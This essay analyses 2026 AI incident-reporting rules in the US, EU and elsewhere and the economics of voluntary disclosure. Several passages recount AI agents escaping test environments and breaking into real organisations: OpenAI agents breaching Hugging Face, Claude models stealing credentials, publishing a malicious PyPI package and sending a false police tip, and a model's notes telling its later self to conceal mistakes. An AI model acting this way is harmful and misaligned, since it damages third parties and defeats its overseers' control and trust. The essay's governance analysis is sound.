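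Some of the smaller cases that OpenAI disclosed in September, such as a model's notes instructing its later self to conceal mistakes, come closer to the kind of deception that developers must report. OpenAI would still have to decide whether those notes demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

Even if the law had applied to the Hugging Face breach, it might not have produced much information. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July and announced its role the next day. Counting from 20 July, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July and California's on 4 August. A compliant report could also have been shorter than OpenAI's announcement. Arnold and Llerena list questions they would want answered, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long detection took, and whether OpenAI had seen earlier warning signs.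 The state laws do not require developers to answer any of these.

### The EU's rules

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers (developers) of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

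The code of practice for general-purpose AI interprets "undue delay" as a set number of days for each type of incident. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for an infringement of fundamental rights. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act.

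The code also requires much more detail than the American laws. An initial report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response, and any actions the company recommends to authorities. The company then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report includes a root cause analysis and any connected patterns, such as data on near misses, though a near miss does not itself trigger a report. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal is unsure whether this will hold in practice.

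*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 with the EU Act that found other gaps, including the lack of any way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. This could matter in a case like DseWiki, because no single post on a neglected wiki is serious and the rules provide no way to treat 15,000 of them together as a serious incident.

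Article 73 of the Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to the national authority where the incident happened. The deadline is normally 15 days, but it is shorter for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty covers finished systems in particular uses, so it has little relevance to a developer testing a general-purpose model.

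The Hugging Face breach fits the Act's definition of a serious incident poorly. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The breach killed nobody, and a site for sharing AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure. The breach might count as an infringement of fundamental rights if the agents exposed personal data, but Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks did not expose any. Hugging Face presumably spent money on repairs, but that is hard to describe as serious harm to property.

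The breach fits the code of practice much better than the Act, because the code sets a specific deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines also count such breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding. OpenAI had signed the code, so staying silent would probably have broken that commitment, while a violation of the Act would have been harder to prove. Because OpenAI reported the case to the AI Office, nobody had to decide whether silence would have violated either one.

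### Does the EU Act apply to models under test?

A second doubt about the EU Act concerns timing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI models before they reach the market. Many of the best-known incidents of 2026 happened during tests. If the exemption covers those tests, a company may have no duty to report what its newest model does, even though that model is probably its most capable.

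OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that an internal evaluation is "testing" and that the exemption makes no exception for tests that go wrong. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent loose on the internet is operating in the real world. But the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and neither company intended to run one.

The argument for applying the Act starts from the developer's duty to manage a model's risks. According to act legal, the reporting commitments in the code of practice cover a model's entire lifecycle, including the period before release. Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by the Greek news site Newsit, said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission could then pursue the companies for poor risk management without proving that the escape itself was a reportable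 incident.

It may also matter which model was involved. Arnold and Llerena say that the Hugging Face agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released. The exemption is a better defence for the unreleased model than for any model already on sale in Europe. The state laws largely avoid this problem because they apply to a company once it starts training a frontier model, and their reporting forms include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. A New York official could therefore receive a report about an unreleased model that injured someone, but it is uncertain whether an EU official could demand one.

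### How far the Commission has gone

The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq. Some concerned safety, security and the monitoring of models, and the Commission did not name the recipients. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data.

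In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about the breakouts and asked whether the incidents had affected organisations in the EU. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that the AI Office had found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and "opened an investigation". But a Commission spokesperson said it had sent only requests for information and was assessing both companies' answers, Newsit reported. Newsit also cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings in December or possibly January.

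The two accounts mostly differ over what counts as an investigation. A request for information is legally a preliminary step, although many people would call asking questions and studying the answers an investigation. The Commission can follow a request with its own evaluation of a model, order corrective measures, and in serious cases restrict the model's sale in the EU. It can also fine a company for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer. By the Commission's account, it had not opened formal proceedings against either company over the breakouts, and the requests are not a finding that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law.

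### China and other jurisdictions

China's main reporting rules concern illegal content and damage to networks. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in 2023, require a provider that finds illegal content to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Separate rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. A Chinese company whose agent broke into another firm might have to report under the network rules. It is less clear that either set of rules would cover an agent that ignored its instructions without damaging a network or producing illegal content.

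Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Only 22% of the relevant provisions they found were in binding law. Required reports tended to go through channels built for other purposes, and the duty to report usually fell on the organisations that use AI rather than those that build the models.

### What the White House has asked for

The voluntary White House accord of 29 September is mainly about preventing incidents, not reporting them. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies' internal controls should prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. The accord seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

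Ten days later, on 9 October, the administration took a much firmer tone. The White House task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, said that reporting was a national security duty and not optional. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) The statement named no penalties, but it said the administration would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

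The statement almost certainly created no new legal duty. In the United States, a binding duty on private companies has to come from a statute or from an agency rule authorised by statute. Press accounts of the statement mention neither. President Trump had announced the Force only five days earlier, in a social media post that, as El Cronista noted, did not indicate its powers.

Officials' next steps also suggest that they had not yet created a duty. On 12 October Scott Kupor, the Force's vice chair, said that developers must tell the government when problems arise, but he cited existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility law, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The Force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process, as Hoefer described. The Force has 120 days from its creation,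 until about 1 February 2027, to give the president its recommendations.

A company would still be unwise to ignore the statement. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead the Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, and his agency can investigate misleading claims about safety. Michael's department is also a large potential customer. But a prosecutor could not charge the developer in the garage example with disobeying the statement of 9 October if it told nobody about the bogus application.

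### The voluntary practices of 16 October

A week after the statement, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published the voluntary practices that define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit limits, whether or not they cause harm. A near miss must have presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

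The Hugging Face breach is clearly a control incident. The agents left the test environment without being instructed to, defeated a security measure in doing so, and broke into another company, which is surely significant. The agencies' examples of control incidents, as the National Law Review lists them, include unauthorised messages to outside parties and unauthorised financial transactions. The false police tip closely matches the first example. This classification does not depend on injury, financial loss or deception.

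The practices also address the people whom the state laws leave out. An organisation should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised, even if they were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their response teams. Services Australia and the host of DseWiki would both have benefited from an earlier warning. The organisation should also make any legally required reports, then voluntarily send NIST and the NSA information about control incidents and near misses, focusing on what the agent did without permission and why.

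The agencies say the document is not legal guidance, but it could gain legal weight indirectly. The National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. Someone suing a developer could then point to a practice in the document that the developer ignored.

State law could also make federal guidance binding. California and New York may accept a federal guidance document as a substitute for their own reporting rules if its standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chose the substitute would break state law if it failed to follow the guidance. The October practices probably would not qualify, because reporting to NIST and the NSA is at the company's discretion, but a revised version with firm deadlines might. Illinois has a similar arrangement but would also require the federal standard to include independent audits.

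### Bills in Congress

Several bills would create the federal reporting duty that the Super Intelligence Force announced but could not impose. One, covered by CNA in September, would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills.

The FRONTIER Act addresses the Hugging Face problem most directly. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the breach. That version would have given any developer above the 10^26 threshold 72 hours to report an incident to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. Unauthorised access to model weights, deception of a developer and loss of control would all have been reportable even if they caused no harm. An agent that broke out of its test environment would probably have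 counted as a loss of control, though the bill could have been clearer about this. Reports would have required about as little information as the states require: the date, the reason the event qualified, and whether it involved internal use. The under secretary would have had no power to demand documents, so a developer could have filed a few vague sentences and provided nothing more.

The July version would also have replaced the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), neither the revised FRONTIER Act nor its two main rivals would override stronger state laws. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

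The two rival proposals would let officials learn about a model without relying on its developer to report. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, giving the regulator a chance to ask what had gone wrong in testing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator on site when an agent escaped might not need to wait for a report, though one evaluator could hardly follow every test. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, state laws would remain the main source of American reporting duties for frontier developers until the second half of 2028.

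## Will developers disclose if silence looks suspicious?

The main theoretical argument against a reporting mandate, drawn from the economics of selling, is that if customers treat a company's silence as bad news, every company except the worst has a reason to disclose, so the law need not require it. Economists call this unraveling. The two standard accounts are Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*.

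### How unraveling works

Suppose five developers sell agents to hospitals. Anyone who saw a developer's logs could use the incidents and near misses in them to score its safety out of 100. The five scores are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Hospitals know the scores but not which developer has which, and they pay more for a safer product.

If all five stay silent, hospitals treat each as average, at 50. The developer with 90 loses money this way, so it publishes its record. The remaining four average 40, so the developer with 70 has even more reason to publish than before. That leaves an average of 30, and the developer with 50 publishes. The last two average 20, and the developer with 30 publishes. The one with 10 has nothing to gain by publishing, but hospitals can now infer its record from its silence. The developers can all make these decisions at once, since each can work out in advance how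 the others will behave.

Grossman showed that the argument works even with a single seller. In his example, a box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller may label it vaguely but not falsely. If the label is blank, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". The buyer likewise takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. Hospitals would similarly read a developer's claim of "fewer than 20 incidents" as 19, so the developer gains nothing by being vague. Milgrom called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" and showed that a salesman who faces it does best to disclose everything.

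Grossman concluded that if disclosure is free, the government has no reason to require it. He thought a broad duty to disclose could even do harm, because sellers who feared lawsuits over omissions would disclose a mass of irrelevant facts, and buyers would struggle to find the ones that matter. His argument does assume a law against lying, so it still leaves the government a role. He also urged "extreme caution" about the policy conclusion, because the result fails when disclosure is costly.

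Unraveling requires that outsiders can check reports, that disclosure places no burden on the developer, that the audience knows the developer has the information, and that the audience draws the right conclusion from silence. None of these conditions fully holds for AI developers, so it matters how much each shortfall lets them withhold.

### If disclosure is costly

Verrecchia (1983) worked out what happens when disclosure has a price. Suppose developers' records are spread evenly from 0, the worst, to 1, the best, and that a developer earns x if customers believe its record is x. Publishing costs c. There will be some cutoff, t, below which developers stay silent. Customers know this, so they value a silent developer at the average of the silent group, which is t/2. A developer exactly at the cutoff must do equally well either way:

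t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

If publishing costs 0.1, the worst fifth of developers stay silent. At 0.25, half do, and at 0.5, nobody gains by publishing. The cutoff is twice the cost because silence looks less suspicious as more developers choose it. Each developer that joins the silent group has a better record than those already in it, which raises the group's average.

This formula assumes that disclosure costs every developer the same amount, which is reasonable for staff time and legal review. But fear of lawsuits falls mainly on developers with something bad to report. Suppose the cost is 0.2 for the worst possible record and falls steadily to zero for a perfect one. The average cost is still 0.1, but the worst 29% of developers now stay silent instead of the worst 20%. Liability therefore suppresses more information than a flat cost with the same average, and that information is about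 the developers people most need to hear about.

Companies' behaviour fits this reasonably well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on what they publish, found that only four of 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models for risks before release and reported the results on release. Companies published results about capabilities much more readily, because those help to sell the product, while reporting risks could invite lawsuits. Some of the other nine may not have run the tests, so we can't tell how many were hiding anything. But if customers had been punishing silence heavily, more of the nine would presumably have tested and reported.

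If developers stay silent because reporting would hurt them, a mandate would make them bear that loss, so their silence doesn't by itself justify one. When a report would take engineers a month to write or help attackers repeat a break-in, the mandate uses up something of value, and a legislature should weigh that against the benefit. When the developer would owe compensation to somebody its agent harmed, the money goes to the victim and society as a whole loses little, so this loss counts much less against a mandate, even though the developer has the same reason to avoid it.

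### If the developer might have nothing to disclose

Hospitals can't be sure that a developer has looked through its logs, or that it would recognise an incident if it had, whereas a buyer of apples can be sure that the seller has looked in the box. Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) studied this problem. Applied to developers, their model assumes that a developer has evidence about its record only with probability p, that a developer without evidence can't prove that it has none, and that disclosure is again free.

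The silent group now has two parts. A fraction 1 − p of all developers have no evidence, and their average record is 1/2. Another fraction, p × t, have evidence of a record below the cutoff, and their average is t/2. Customers can't tell the two apart, so they value every silent developer at the average of the whole group. At the cutoff, that average must equal t:

[(1 − p)/2 + p × t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t] = t.

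Solving for t gives t = s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − p. If p is 0.75, s is 0.5 and the cutoff is one third. If p is 0.96, s is 0.2 and the cutoff is one sixth.

| Chance that a developer has evidence | Informed developers that stay silent | All developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 in 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 1 in 6 | 20% | 80% |
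| 99% | 1 in 11 | 10% | 90% |

Disclosure increases slowly as customers become surer that a developer has looked. Even when they are 96% sure, a sixth of the developers that have looked can keep bad records to themselves. This happens even though customers make no mistake. They know that four out of five silent developers are hiding something, but they can't tell which four, so they must give all five the same benefit of the doubt.

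Inconclusive tests also make it easier to hide bad results. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's test sometimes fails to settle whether a product is good. The seller announces good results and says nothing about bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. AI developers can probably often hide bad safety results in the same way, because people can argue about whether a test measured the right thing.

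Developers were slow to discover some incidents in 2026, as Anthropic was with its false police tip. This suggests that p, the probability that a developer knows what its agents have done, was well below one. An outsider in June could reasonably have thought that a quiet developer did not know about its agents' actions.

Google's case is close to a natural test of unraveling. Under the simple theory, Google's silence should have begun to look bad once the other three developers had disclosed their break-ins during Irregular's tests, and Google should have spoken up. It said nothing until a newspaper asked. The public did not know that Irregular had given Google evidence, so to most people the company's silence looked the same as having nothing to report. Google may also have sincerely thought the episode too minor to publish. The theory doesn't account for this possibility because it assumes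 that everyone agrees on what counts as a bad record.

This suggests a milder rule than full mandatory reporting. The law could require each developer to state whether it has searched its logs for incidents, over what period and by what method, but let it decide whether to publish what it found. A developer would then look guilty if it reported a search but withheld the results, or careless if it reported that it had not searched. The rule would work only if someone could check the statements, and developers might respond by searching less thoroughly. But silent developers could no longer rely on the possibility that they had not searched, which is their main protection in this model.

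### If nobody can check

Grossman restricted his main result to facts that anybody can easily verify after the sale, such as the number of oranges in a box. He contrasted these with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which no patient can check. If hospitals can't check safety records, any developer can claim 90, so hospitals have no reason to believe the claim, and the developer that really has 90 can't show that its claim is true.

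Milgrom noticed a second requirement that is harder to meet. The buyer must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as each fact in the report. AI incidents pose the same problem as the garage application, since an outsider can often confirm a single incident but not that the developer has listed them all.

Milgrom also studied a buyer who can absorb only some of the facts. If a salesman has many test results and the buyer has time for only ten, the salesman presents the ten best. A careful buyer therefore assumes that every missing result is no better than the worst of those ten. AI companies could do the same with model cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers may disclose selectively to look good,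 and discusses "safetywashing", in which a company publishes impressive safety measures that do little for safety. It suggests remedies including outside audits and independent tests. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) says that developers may be reluctant to publish stress tests of the models they use in-house, which are deliberate attempts to get around safeguards, if the results show that the safeguards are weak.

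Milgrom's careful buyer can still make a sensible estimate because he knows how many results exist and that the salesman has seen them. A reader of a model card usually knows neither. The company could have run 12 safety tests or 1,200, and the reader learns little about a test he has never heard of by assuming its result was no better than the worst one published.

Grossman suggested that a seller can offer a warranty when customers cannot verify its records. Suppose a careful developer's agents have a 2% chance each year of causing a customer $10 million in damage, and a careless developer's have a 20% chance. A promise to pay for the damage would cost the careful developer $200,000 a year on average and the careless one $2 million. A hospital with full cover would not need to know which developer it had hired, and it would be right to suspect a developer that offered only partial cover.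 If developers routinely offered such warranties, customers would have much less need for reports.

Such a warranty requires both sides to agree on whether the breakdown happened, who caused it and what it cost. Agents' misbehaviour can be hard to trace, as it was on DseWiki. The developer must also be able to pay, which it may not be after a disaster. Grossman was surprised that sellers did not use warranties more often.

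He also allowed that a broad disclosure law has the one advantage of helping buyers who don't know what to ask. A house can have so many kinds of defect that it is easier for the seller to mention the ones he knows about than for the buyer to list them all. The same is true of AI agents. Before September 2026, a hospital would hardly have thought to ask a developer whether its agents had taken over a German programmers' wiki.

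### If people misread silence

Suppose disclosure is free, every developer has evidence of its record and anyone can check that evidence, but a fraction n of customers naively assume that a silent developer's record is average. The rest judge silence correctly. The worst n/(1 + n) of developers will then stay silent. This is the worst fifth if a quarter of customers are naive, and the worst third if half are.

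*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested in a laboratory whether people are this naive. A sender saw a secret whole number from one to five and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when receivers guessed high. If both had reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom expected, senders would have reported every number from two upwards, and receivers would have guessed one whenever the sender said nothing.

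Instead, senders reported high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. The experimenters also asked senders how they expected receivers to guess. The senders' expectations were accurate on average, and those who expected generous guesses withheld more. So the senders understood that they could earn more by withholding low numbers.

The receivers made their mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. The same could happen with AI, because a hospital that buys from a silent developer may never learn what the developer was hiding, and so has no chance to become more suspicious. But the players were strangers in a simple game with small stakes. A hospital group spending millions has lawyers and can demand answers before it signs.

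A field study of salad dressings points the same way. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, used supermarket sales data to compare dressings before and after a US law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, almost all low-fat dressings carried a label, roughly as unraveling predicts for the better products. Most of the fattier ones did not, and the unlabeled dressings varied widely in fat content, so the process had stopped partway. After the law required labels on all dressings, the fattiest lost a significant share of the market.

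If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled dressings, they would have learned nothing bad from the labels, and the fattiest brands should not have lost sales. Labels cost little to print and manufacturers knew what was in the bottle, so shoppers misreading silence is a better explanation than either of the previous two. The law also standardised the labels, which may account for some of the change. Still, the mandate made a difference for salad dressing, where the conditions for unraveling were far better than they are in AI.

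A shared monitoring body could easily help customers who misread silence without compelling developers to report. A VoxEU column on these experiments argues that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". The body could publish a list of developers that had declined to report, or require sales contracts to include the words "this developer does not disclose incidents". Either measure should work fairly well on customers who would care about the silence if they noticed it, but neither would reduce the costs of reporting or affect developers that have not looked for incidents.

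### Who is able to punish silence?

The original papers also assume, without emphasizing it, that the people who notice the silence can penalize the company for it. Grossman's consumers do this by offering a lower price. Many of the people whom AI agents harmed in 2026 were not deciding whether to buy anything. Services Australia, for example, could not have made OpenAI disclose the Medicare breach sooner by offering a lower price for the agent that broke in.

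Paying customers may care mostly about what an agent does to them. A hospital wants to know whether the agent will mix up its patients' files, but has less reason to pay extra for an agent that leaves other people's websites alone. If customers pay only a fraction w as much for a good record, the cutoff below which developers stay silent rises from 2c to 2c/w. With a disclosure cost c of 0.1, the worst fifth of developers stay silent when w is 1, and all of them do when w is 0.2.

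Suspicion of silence is more likely to make developers disclose incidents that hurt their customers than incidents that hurt strangers, and most of the best-known incidents of 2026 hurt strangers. This is the weakest point in the case for relying on suspicion, because better information doesn't fix it. Every hospital could know exactly what a developer's silence meant and still buy the product if the harm fell on others.

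Other audiences can respond on strangers' behalf. Insurers can raise premiums, employees can leave, and investors who fear lawsuits can sell their shares. A government can do more than any of them if it controls something the developer needs. Milgrom intended his model to cover regulated firms as well as salesmen. If a regulator had to approve each new AI model, as the MONITOR Act proposes, it could refuse any application that left out the results of incident searches. Developers would then volunteer the information for the reasons Grossman gave. Their disclosure would still be voluntary in a narrow sense, but it would depend on a legal power at least as strong as a duty to report.

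Developers currently leave themselves a lot of latitude in their promises to governments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, examined one from Google DeepMind. The policy says the company will "aim to share" information with governments if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with. The company decides what to share and does not commit to publishing its evaluation reports when it releases a model. An official who hears nothing under such a policy can't tell whether the model is safe or the company decided that sharing would not help.

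### Could disclosure speed up a race?

Arguably, some disclosures make the world more dangerous, because a developer that learns how close its rival is may cut corners to stay ahead.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models this as a race between two states to develop a powerful technology such as advanced AI. Each state starts with some capability and chooses a target safety level from 0 to 1. More safety means slower progress, and the winner's safety level is the chance that it avoids a disaster affecting both states. Losing the race is better than a disaster but worse than winning, and "enmity" is the size of the gap between winning and losing.

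Learning the rival's capability can then raise or lower safety. If the states find that they are far apart, the leader can be careful with little risk of losing, and the laggard has little to gain from recklessness. If they are close, both cut safety to get in front. Which effect is stronger depends on how "decisive" the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead produces a win. In the extreme case, where the slightest lead always wins, the leader's safety is the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives the leader a 50% chance of avoiding disaster, while a gap of 0.09 gives it a 10% chance.

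An earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues (2016) assumed that luck plays no part in who wins, and found that open information was more dangerous than secrecy when enmity was high. Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that openness becomes the safer option when luck plays a larger part. In the case they plot, the switch comes at a decisiveness of 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning, but nobody has measured decisiveness for AI.

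Their historical examples are similarly mixed. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States saw that its rival was close and hurried. But Soviet secrecy had the same effect. The Americans couldn't check Soviet boasts about missile production, so they built up their own arsenal, and by 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviets' four.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of openness, using a model of two AI firms. Each firm can race, pause or go at any speed in between, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady pace. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both can therefore gain by "pacing", or advancing no faster than safety does.

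Suppose two firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety research, and that they face a constant yearly risk of disaster whenever they are ahead of that research. Both are better off keeping pace if the risk exceeds 5% a year. They may still race, because at intermediate levels of risk either behavior can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. At low levels of risk, both firms race.

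Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model. Pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The longer the delay, the more tempting it is to abandon pacing. Under this assumption, transparency about internal models makes the race safer.

The two models give different results mainly because firms can do different things with the information in each. In the first, each firm chooses its level of safety once and can't react to the other's choice. In the second, each can watch the other and respond, so cheating brings retaliation. AI companies release new systems every few months and watch one another closely, which is more like the second model. But that model assumes hidden capabilities create no risk until deployment, and several of the 2026 incidents involved systems still being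 tested.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence about how people react to a rival's choices. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe option, which moved them one step forward, and an unsafe one, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants often chose the unsafe option, even when the maximum was 90%.

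The results did not support the researchers' main preregistered hypotheses. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and neither did a person's general attitude to risk. In further analysis of data from the 338 participants, an opponent's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round. People who had fallen behind also took more risks than people who were ahead, though the evidence for this was weaker. Every participant could see the opponent's moves, so the experiment can't show whether hiding them would have been safer. If companies behave the same way, learning that a rival has cut corners could encourage them to do the same, while learning that it has been careful could encourage caution.

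All of this concerns what developers know about a rival's capabilities or conduct, but an incident report may reveal little about either. A competitor would learn almost nothing from the garage application about how advanced the agent was. Competitors learned much more from the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's account revealed that it had an unreleased model more powerful than the one on sale. A developer can leave such details out of a public notice and still send them to a monitoring body. A confidential report under the state laws would therefore give rivals less to react to than the voluntary accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026.

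## What do others lose when a developer opts out?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents, and within a day it had found three break-ins by its own models. If OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, Anthropic and the organisations its models had attacked would probably have remained unaware of those break-ins.

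### What Anthropic found

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems.

All six were hacking exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and find hidden text. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the fictional company, found a real one with the same name online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen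 real systems ran the package within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude stole and used. In the last run, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The earliest break-in happened in April. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything, so they would not have reported it. Anthropic was not especially likely to find the runs on its own either. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts. It did not give the sample's size. If the sample was a random 10%, there was a 47% chance that it included at least one of the six runs, and about a 1 in 300 chance that it included all three incidents.

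OpenAI's announcement was enough to start the search, and Anthropic later used the details OpenAI published to build simulated break-outs. It ran these simulations on a model it had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating. That model tended to escape its simulated test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did nothing as bad in the same simulations. These results give any developer evidence that flawed training tasks can cause such behaviour.

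Anthropic's search may also have helped Google and Meta find out what their models had done. Anthropic told Irregular about the break-ins on 27 July, and Irregular warned other developers in late July.

### A misleading average

Suppose ten developers run their agents for the same number of hours. Eight have 2 incidents per million agent-hours and two have 20, so the true average is 5.6. If the two with 20 opt out, the shared monitoring body receives reports only from the other eight and calculates an average of 2. An insurer that used that average to set premiums for all ten would collect only about 36% of what it paid out in claims.

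This error is selection bias. To work out its size, let R be 1 for a developer that reports and 0 for one that doesn't, let Y be a developer's incident rate, and let P(R) be the share of developers that report. Then:

average among reporters − true average = Cov(R, Y) / P(R).

The covariance Cov(R, Y) is negative if developers that report tend to have lower incident rates than the rest. It equals the average of R × Y minus the product of the averages of R and Y. Here it is 1.6 − (0.8 × 5.6) = −2.88. Dividing by 0.8 gives −3.6, which is 2 − 5.6.

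The number of developers does not appear in the formula, so if there were 1,000 developers in the same proportions and the worst fifth opted out, the body would still calculate an average of 2. It would also have 800 consistent reports, which would probably make it more confident in that incorrect average.

Opting out does much less damage when it has nothing to do with a developer's record. Suppose that two of the ten developers drop out by lot:

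| Who drops out | Chance | Average among the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Two with low rates | 28 in 45 | 6.5 |
| One of each | 16 in 45 | 4.25 |
| Two with high rates | 1 in 45 | 2 |

The body's figure is too high in 28 of the 45 draws and too low in the other 17. These errors average to zero over many draws, and only one draw in 45 is as misleading as selective opting out. The random error shrinks as the number of developers grows, but the error from selective opting out stays the same.

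The body usually can't tell why developers are missing, but it can calculate the best and worst cases, an approach that the economist Charles Manski developed. If the missing rates could lie anywhere from 0 to 50, the true average lies between 1.6 and 11.6. A regulator that would step in at an average of 5 can't decide from the eight reports alone. Outside researchers could raise the lower limit to 3.6 if they found enough traces on public websites to show that both missing developers had rates of at least 10. Lowering the upper limit from outside is much harder, because finding no more traces doesn't show that nothing else happened.

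The body can calculate these limits only if it knows how active the missing developers are. If the two that opted out actually ran half of all agent-hours, the true average would be 11 and the limits would be 1 and 26. A developer that refuses to discuss incidents could therefore help a good deal by publishing its agent-hours, which would reveal little about its customers.

Anthropic's figures have a similar gap. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Greg Casar (2026), a US congressman, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered his questions about which models, dates and types of test the total covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones. If only 1,000 of the runs took place in environments like the faulty ones, the rate there was much higher, at one in 167. The three break-ins were not the only times a Claude model had acted on real systems without permission,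 since one had sent Philadelphia police the false tip five days before the review began.

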